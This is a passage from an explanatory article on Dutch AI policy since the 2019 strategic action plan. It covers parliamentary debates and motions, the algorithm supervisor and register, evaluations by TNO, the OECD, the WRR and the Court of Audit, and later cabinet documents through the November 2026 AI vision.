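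Buitenweg objected that supervisors with the power to check algorithms were not using that power. Keijzer's point about expertise is a good reason to leave hospitals to the health inspectorate and banks to the financial supervisors, but it does not address that objection.

Moorlag also asked Keijzer to involve human rights groups such as Amnesty International. Keijzer did not know whether her ministry had consulted Amnesty on the plan, but agreed that it should look beyond the usual participants. Buitenweg made a similar complaint about the Dutch AI Coalition, whose representatives had admitted in a briefing that they had thought about civil society only at a late stage.

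### Privacy law and research

Independent member Wybren van Haga had the opposite worry, that strict privacy law damaged the datasets researchers needed for AI. He said privacy should matter when someone applies a system, not while researchers are developing it. Buitenweg replied that this would let anyone collect everything first, including the marks in a school's pupil records, and ask about privacy only at the end.

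Wiersma gave the example of SkinVision, which made an app for detecting skin cancer and needed patient data from hospitals. Some hospitals made this difficult even when patients agreed. Wiersma asked for a team that could step in and, if necessary, arrange an exception. Keijzer thought many people misunderstood the General Data Protection Regulation, which she said had "one big button", consent. But consent had not solved SkinVision's problem with these hospitals.

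The cabinet later rejected the general argument. In written answers about the European Commission's white paper on AI, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), it said it saw no direct relation between how much a country values privacy and how fast it innovates. It considered money, digital infrastructure and good universities more important. The cabinet cited no research for this, but Van Haga had offered little more than a newspaper report as evidence.

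### Motions and votes after the debate

The chair closed the debate of 12 March by reading out Keijzer's two formal promises. These were a letter on research money by the end of April and information about researchers who leave, and neither concerned government algorithms.

The letter on research money was late, and Keijzer was still working on it when the House returned to the subject on 4 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën* (2020). Wiersma, Amhaouch and Eppo Bruins of the Christian Union tabled a motion to spend the remaining increase in the science agenda on key technologies such as AI. Keijzer advised against it because the budget belonged to the education minister. Amhaouch asked whether the plan was still on schedule now that the coronavirus had shut down much of the country, but got no reply.

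In her motion, Buitenweg asked the cabinet to map the risks of intrusive algorithms in the private sector and to see whether the guidelines for public bodies could apply there until there was European law. Keijzer said that research was under way and that national measures would be premature because digital services cross borders. Asked whether the research covered impact assessments, she did not have the answer to hand. Van Haga and Thierry Baudet, the leader of Forum for Democracy, wanted an ambitious Dutch AI strategy as soon as possible, and Keijzer replied that the country had one.

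The House voted on the motions on 9 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën* (2020) records that Wiersma postponed his motion and that the House rejected the other two. Buitenweg's failed because Labour mistakenly did not vote for it. The parties in favour held 67 of the 150 seats, and Labour's nine would have given them a majority of 76. Immediately after the vote, the Labour member Attje Kuiken said that her party supported the motion and that she had been too quick. The chair had her correction entered in the record.

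A vote that autumn showed the limits of the parties' agreement on discrimination. In March, Amhaouch had said that his party, the CDA, did not want fraud-detection algorithms that mainly select people with a migration background. In November, the House voted on a motion, tabled in a debate about the police, against any algorithm that uses ethnicity as a risk factor. The motion failed, with D66 and the Christian Union in favour and the CDA and the VVD against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Politie* (2020).

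### From watchdog to coordinator

In May 2019, VVD member Jan Middendorp submitted a paper with the party's own proposals on human control of algorithms, on the same day as the first motion by Verhoeven and Van der Molen. In her October letter, Ollongren presented the measures on coordinating policy and strengthening supervision as a partial response to the paper. The full response came on 20 April 2020, when Dekker and two state secretaries, one of them Keijzer, sent the Tweede Kamer the *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020). The cabinet expected to decide around the summer whether to set up a task force on the rules and supervision for algorithms.

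Rutte's next cabinet accepted the idea of an algorithm watchdog, which Keijzer had resisted. Its coalition agreement of December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor to guard against discrimination and arbitrary treatment. The supervisor opened in January 2023 as a department of the data protection authority rather than a new organisation. It identifies the risks of algorithms across sectors and helps other supervisors work together. Those supervisors kept their own powers, so Keijzer's division of labour by sector survived. Whether the department meets Buitenweg's objection depends on how often supervisors now inspect algorithms without a complaint.

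The government also opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, more than three years after Verhoeven had complained that nobody kept a list. The register had a blanket exemption for law enforcement, which a motion in the Tweede Kamer's records for 2022–2023 asked the cabinet to drop. The motion also asked the cabinet to give a reason whenever it withheld an algorithm. Tweede Kamer records show that in February 2025 DENK's Doğukan Ergin was still asking for a list of all algorithms that select people without meaningful human involvement and with possible consequences for them. A motion of May 2024, also in the Tweede Kamer's records, revived Moorlag's certification idea. It proposed a Dutch quality mark for high-risk algorithms, which the supervisors would set under the data protection authority's coordination.

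The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to appoint supervisors for AI, so the decision is no longer only up to the Netherlands. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure advised the cabinet to leave as much supervision as possible to the existing sector supervisors, with the two authorities coordinating.

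## Later evaluations and the policies of successor cabinets

TNO published the most direct evaluation of the 2019 plan in September 2023. *Comparison of AI Strategies in Finland, Sweden and The Netherlands* (Lazo, Bodea et al., 2023) studied the plan together with the Dutch AI Coalition and AiNed, which both grew out of it. Research institutes in Finland and Sweden did the same for their own countries.

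### TNO's interviews

The researchers read policy documents and interviewed nine people for about an hour each, with open questions about the plan's aims, process and impact. They sorted the answers into themes and invited all nine to a workshop to check the results. Eight of the nine held or had held a post in the Coalition or AiNed, or belonged to a member organisation. The ninth was a policy adviser at the economic ministry.

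TNO was also an insider. It had helped write the AINED report and set up the Coalition, and the plan's appendix lists it among the recipients of government money. One of the researchers, Frans van Ette, had led the Coalition's working group on data sharing. Lazo and colleagues describe the interviews as opinion research and write that they cannot establish whether any strategic decision was good or bad.

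Those ties make the criticism more believable than the praise. Most interviewees, who had built their work on the plan, could not say clearly what it had achieved. They regarded it as a milestone because it got the ministries to align their AI policies, but they saw it as more an inventory of existing projects than a new agenda. AWTI had written much the same in January 2020. The interviewees also found the plan of little use for measuring results. Some people argued that its writers had only meant it as a snapshot, in which case the title "strategic action plan" raised the wrong expectations.

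The complaint about slowness needs qualifying. Lazo and colleagues count more than three years from the AINED report in autumn 2018 to March 2022, when the first projects received money from the National Growth Fund, but the first of those years passed before the plan existed. Much of the rest was spent waiting for the cabinet to set up the fund and writing one joint proposal, because the economic ministry sent everyone with an AI idea for the fund to the Coalition. The ministry's €23.5 million provided funding in the meantime, and interviewees called it crucial to building up the Coalition, which grew from 65 members to 475 by October 2022.

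Once the money came, it shifted away from the plan's first track, which was about putting AI to use. AiNed had proposed six projects in which companies along a supply chain would develop an application together. The fund's assessors cut this to one because they wanted to see the new format work first. Much of the remaining money went through the research council NWO, which selects mainly on scientific excellence. The interviewees therefore saw a shift towards fundamental research that nobody had decided on. One also worried that scientists and companies make promises in the Coalition and then "take the money and run".

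Interviewees repeated two complaints from 2019 and 2020. Universities were still limiting the number of AI students. Civil society groups were now welcome in the Coalition and paid a lower fee, but they could not be lead applicants for ELSA labs, which are projects on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, and could only join as partners of academic institutions. In the March 2020 committee debate, Buitenweg had raised the late involvement of civil society.

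### Finland, Sweden and the rankings

Like the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland had vague national plans. Sweden's 2018 AI policy statement was non-binding and unfunded, and the Finnish programmes had no budgets of their own. Lazo and colleagues conclude that none of the three strategies contained a concrete roadmap.

The funding around the plans differed. Business Finland, a government agency, ran an AI programme worth €235 million from 2018 to 2021, including company investment, or roughly €11 per inhabitant per year. AiNed's first phase, including its partners' contributions, comes to less than €4 per inhabitant per year. In Sweden, a private foundation had already committed about €500 million over fifteen years to a research programme. Business Finland also reported that exports by the companies it funded grew two and a half times, to €280 million by the end of 2020. The agency was judging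 its own programme, and the companies that applied may already have been growing, but the TNO study has no such figure for the Netherlands.

International rankings are weak evidence that the plan worked. In the Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights, the Netherlands rose from 14th place in 2019 to 5th in 2021, then fell to 10th in 2022. Having a national AI strategy counts toward the score, so publishing the plan improved the ranking regardless of its content. In Stanford University's AI Vibrancy index, which gives more weight to publications, patents and investment, the Netherlands rose from 19th to 12th between 2019 and 2021. Sweden, whose AI statement came with no funding, rose from 24th to 14th over the same period.

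### What the other reviews measured

In 2024 the OECD asked EU governments how far they had carried out the EU's joint plan on AI. Its note on the Netherlands, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, relies on a survey and interviews and is mostly an inventory. It lists many initiatives in place by then, including seven regional AI hubs and NOLAI, a ten-year education laboratory with €91 million from the National Growth Fund. It does not show that these initiatives worked or that they exist because of the plan.

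Of the fifteen initiatives the note lists for data, research and skills, eleven have no funding figure. The OECD explains that the government had folded AI into its general digital policy, which makes spending on AI hard to quantify. The plan's appendix had the same problem in 2019, and nobody had solved it five years later.

In November 2021 the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) published a report on AI, one of the studies the plan had announced. It did not evaluate the plan itself. The council called AI a "system technology", meaning one that changes the whole of society. It made eleven recommendations under five headings: teaching the public what AI is, choosing what the country wants to be good at, involving civil society, regulating, and working with other countries. It also wanted a permanent policy structure for AI, beginning with a coordination centre close to political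 decision-making.

According to Lazo and colleagues, the cabinet took eleven months to respond to the report, and a parliamentary committee debated the response after fourteen months. Their interviewees found the discussions within government mostly defensive. This was a poor way to treat a report that the cabinet itself had requested. The government created two new directorates-general and a committee of senior officials in these years, but they were for digitalisation as a whole rather than AI specifically.

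In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms that public bodies were using, and only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had and counted 433. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register.

Nine algorithms are too few to generalise from, and the 2024 count depends on what the organisations reported. There was no comparable count in 2019, so the audits cannot show whether things had improved or got worse. They are still relevant to the cabinet's choice to start with guidelines and introduce rules later. Five years on, many organisations were not considering the risks before using a system, which is a basic step that such guidelines ask for.

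### The annual updates

Whether the cabinet kept its promise of annual updates depends on what counts as an update. Lazo and colleagues write that no update had taken place by September 2023, but the OECD writes that the updates went into the 2021 digitalisation strategy, a 2022 work agenda on "value-driven" digitalisation and a strategy for the digital economy.

Both descriptions fit the same documents. The cabinet kept writing about AI in its digital strategies, starting with the one Keijzer sent in June 2020, but the action plan no longer seems to have served as a checklist. Neither review mentions a report that goes through the plan's eleven objectives, and by 2024 the government was measuring its digital policy against the indicators of an EU programme. The interviewees at TNO wanted a new version of the AI strategy at least every two years. By comparison, France started the third phase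 of its national strategy in February 2025, and Singapore replaced its 2019 strategy with a second one in 2023.

### The vision on generative AI

The next document specifically about AI, a government-wide vision on generative AI, came in January 2024, a little over a year after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024), State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen, responsible for digitalisation, sent it to parliament with economic affairs minister Adriaansens and education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf. Rutte's fourth cabinet had already resigned by then, so it could commit its successor to very little. An annex lists the motions and promises to parliament that the vision was meant to settle.

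The vision is based on four principles: safety, fairness, human welfare and autonomy, and sustainable prosperity. The OECD summarises its six lines of action as working with others, following developments, applying and adapting the law, improving skills, innovating, and strong supervision. The summary includes no budget.

Most of this continues the third track of the 2019 plan, but the vision, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen (the government's official publications), ties its aims to two newer documents, the 2022 work agenda and the digital economy strategy. The clearest change from Keijzer's time is that supervision and enforcement had become a main part of policy.

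### The digitalisation strategy of 2025

In July 2025 State Secretary Eddie van Marum presented a new Dutch Digitalisation Strategy. Keijzer's ministry had used the same name for a strategy about the whole economy, but the new one is about government, from the ministries to the municipalities. AI is the third of its six priorities, after cloud services and data, according to the government website NL Digital Government.

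This strategy therefore takes up only the part of the 2019 plan about AI in public services. Progress has been slow. A separate vision on how government should use generative AI models is due at the end of 2026, almost three years after the general vision.

A letter to the House, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, said that the work needed a large, structural investment from this and future cabinets, and that a full investment agenda would follow in the first half of 2026.

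The government went clearly further on computing power than it had in 2019. In April 2025 two ministers and a state secretary informed the House about plans and funding for a Dutch AI facility (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief over uitkomsten verkenning AI-faciliteit in Nederland*, 2025). Later that year the Netherlands secured the investment, partly from the EU, for an "AI factory" in the Groningen region, according to *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026). The country also wants a much larger "gigafactory" in South Holland. In February 2026 TNO and two other public organisations launched GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that government agencies are now trying out.

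### The cabinet's AI vision of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten's cabinet published the first government-wide document since 2019 that covers AI as a whole. Its sender was Willemijn Aerdts. Her title is State Secretary for the Digital Economy and Sovereignty (Beelen, 2026, *De agenda van staatssecretaris Willemijn Aerdts*), though English-language reports call her a minister.

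The biggest difference from Keijzer's plan is the emphasis on "sovereignty". In 2019 the fear was that the Netherlands would fall behind. The new letter, 1848.nl's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opens with how much influence the country will keep over a technology already changing society. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Aerdts wants to work with other EU members and with "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The cabinet is hardly turning away from the United States, though, since the Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips and computing power.

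The letter's funding closely resembles that of the 2019 plan. The only sum in its 28 pages is €120 million for taking part in an EU-wide AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. That is less than half of AiNed's 2021 award. The letter says that infrastructure, talent and research need "targeted and structural investment", but gives no amounts. Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the letter a "toothless tiger" and said that AI is not a top priority if there is no budget. Verhoeven had made the same objection to Keijzer.

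The press was also unclear about the sum. The headline of IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) presents one contribution to a European project as the cost of the whole policy.

| Document | Sent by | New money | Compared with the 2019 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 plan | Keijzer | €10 million a year, shared with other key technologies | – |
| Generative AI vision, January 2024 | Van Huffelen, Adriaansens, Dijkgraaf | No sum reported | Continues the track on rights and trust, gives more weight to supervision |
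| Digitalisation strategy, July 2025 | Van Marum | Left to a later investment agenda | Continues only AI in government |
| AI vision, November 2026 | Aerdts | €120 million, set aside earlier | Covers AI as a whole again, adds dependence on foreign powers |

Plans for computing power and data centres will follow in the first quarter of 2027. The cabinet is also considering an AI safety institute modelled on the British one, which studies the risks of the most advanced AI models, such as loss of control over them. An advisory report on the institute is due in December 2026. Jetten had backed such an institute in September, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). The 2019 plan included nothing comparable.

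On the day the vision came out, the cabinet also answered the AI Deltaplan, a private initiative that, like AINED in 2018, had written its own national strategy with concrete recommendations. The reply, 1848.nl's *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), begins by endorsing the call to act now.

In October 2026 State Secretary Eric van den Burg of the Interior Ministry presented plans to shrink central government, and the cabinet is now counting on AI to make large staff cuts possible (Monterie, 2026, *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel*). This makes the Court of Audit's findings more important, because an organisation that must cut staff has a reason to introduce AI systems quickly and fewer people to check them.

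### Who coordinates AI policy

In April 2026, Heijmans and colleagues at the Clingendael Institute for international relations wrote a paper for the Dutch Foreign Ministry comparing the AI strategies of the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore. Only a few pages cover the Netherlands, which they describe as a relatively early mover in Europe because of the 2019 plan. The Dutch plan came before the United Kingdom's national strategy of 2021, but Finland, Sweden and France all had strategies by 2018.

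Their advice on money goes against most of what critics have said since 2019. They warn against following the AI race into enormous general investments and recommend that the Netherlands, like Singapore, pick a few niches where it already has strong companies and valuable data. AWTI had also wanted sharper choices, but with much more money. The two positions can be compatible, since a small budget makes choosing more urgent. Choosing was hard for the Coalition, because when the growth fund made it name priority sectors, the sectors left out objected.

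Clingendael's main criticism, made by Heijmans and colleagues, is that the Netherlands still has to create a government-wide structure that makes a comprehensive AI strategy possible. The WRR had asked for something similar in 2021. In 2024 the OECD found that the three ministries behind the October 2019 letters were still jointly responsible for AI policy. A parliamentary paper on AI from the 2025–2026 session, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, refers readers to separate documents for health care, defence, industry and science.

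Jetten's cabinet has partly addressed the issue by giving Aerdts responsibility for both the digital economy and the rules for AI and algorithms, whereas Keijzer was responsible only for the digital economy. The House is still not satisfied. Four days after the vision appeared, Reijner (2026), in *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie*, reported that parties across the chamber wanted more central direction of digital policy, above all on cyber security. A passage about camera glasses with AI came up in the debate as the example.
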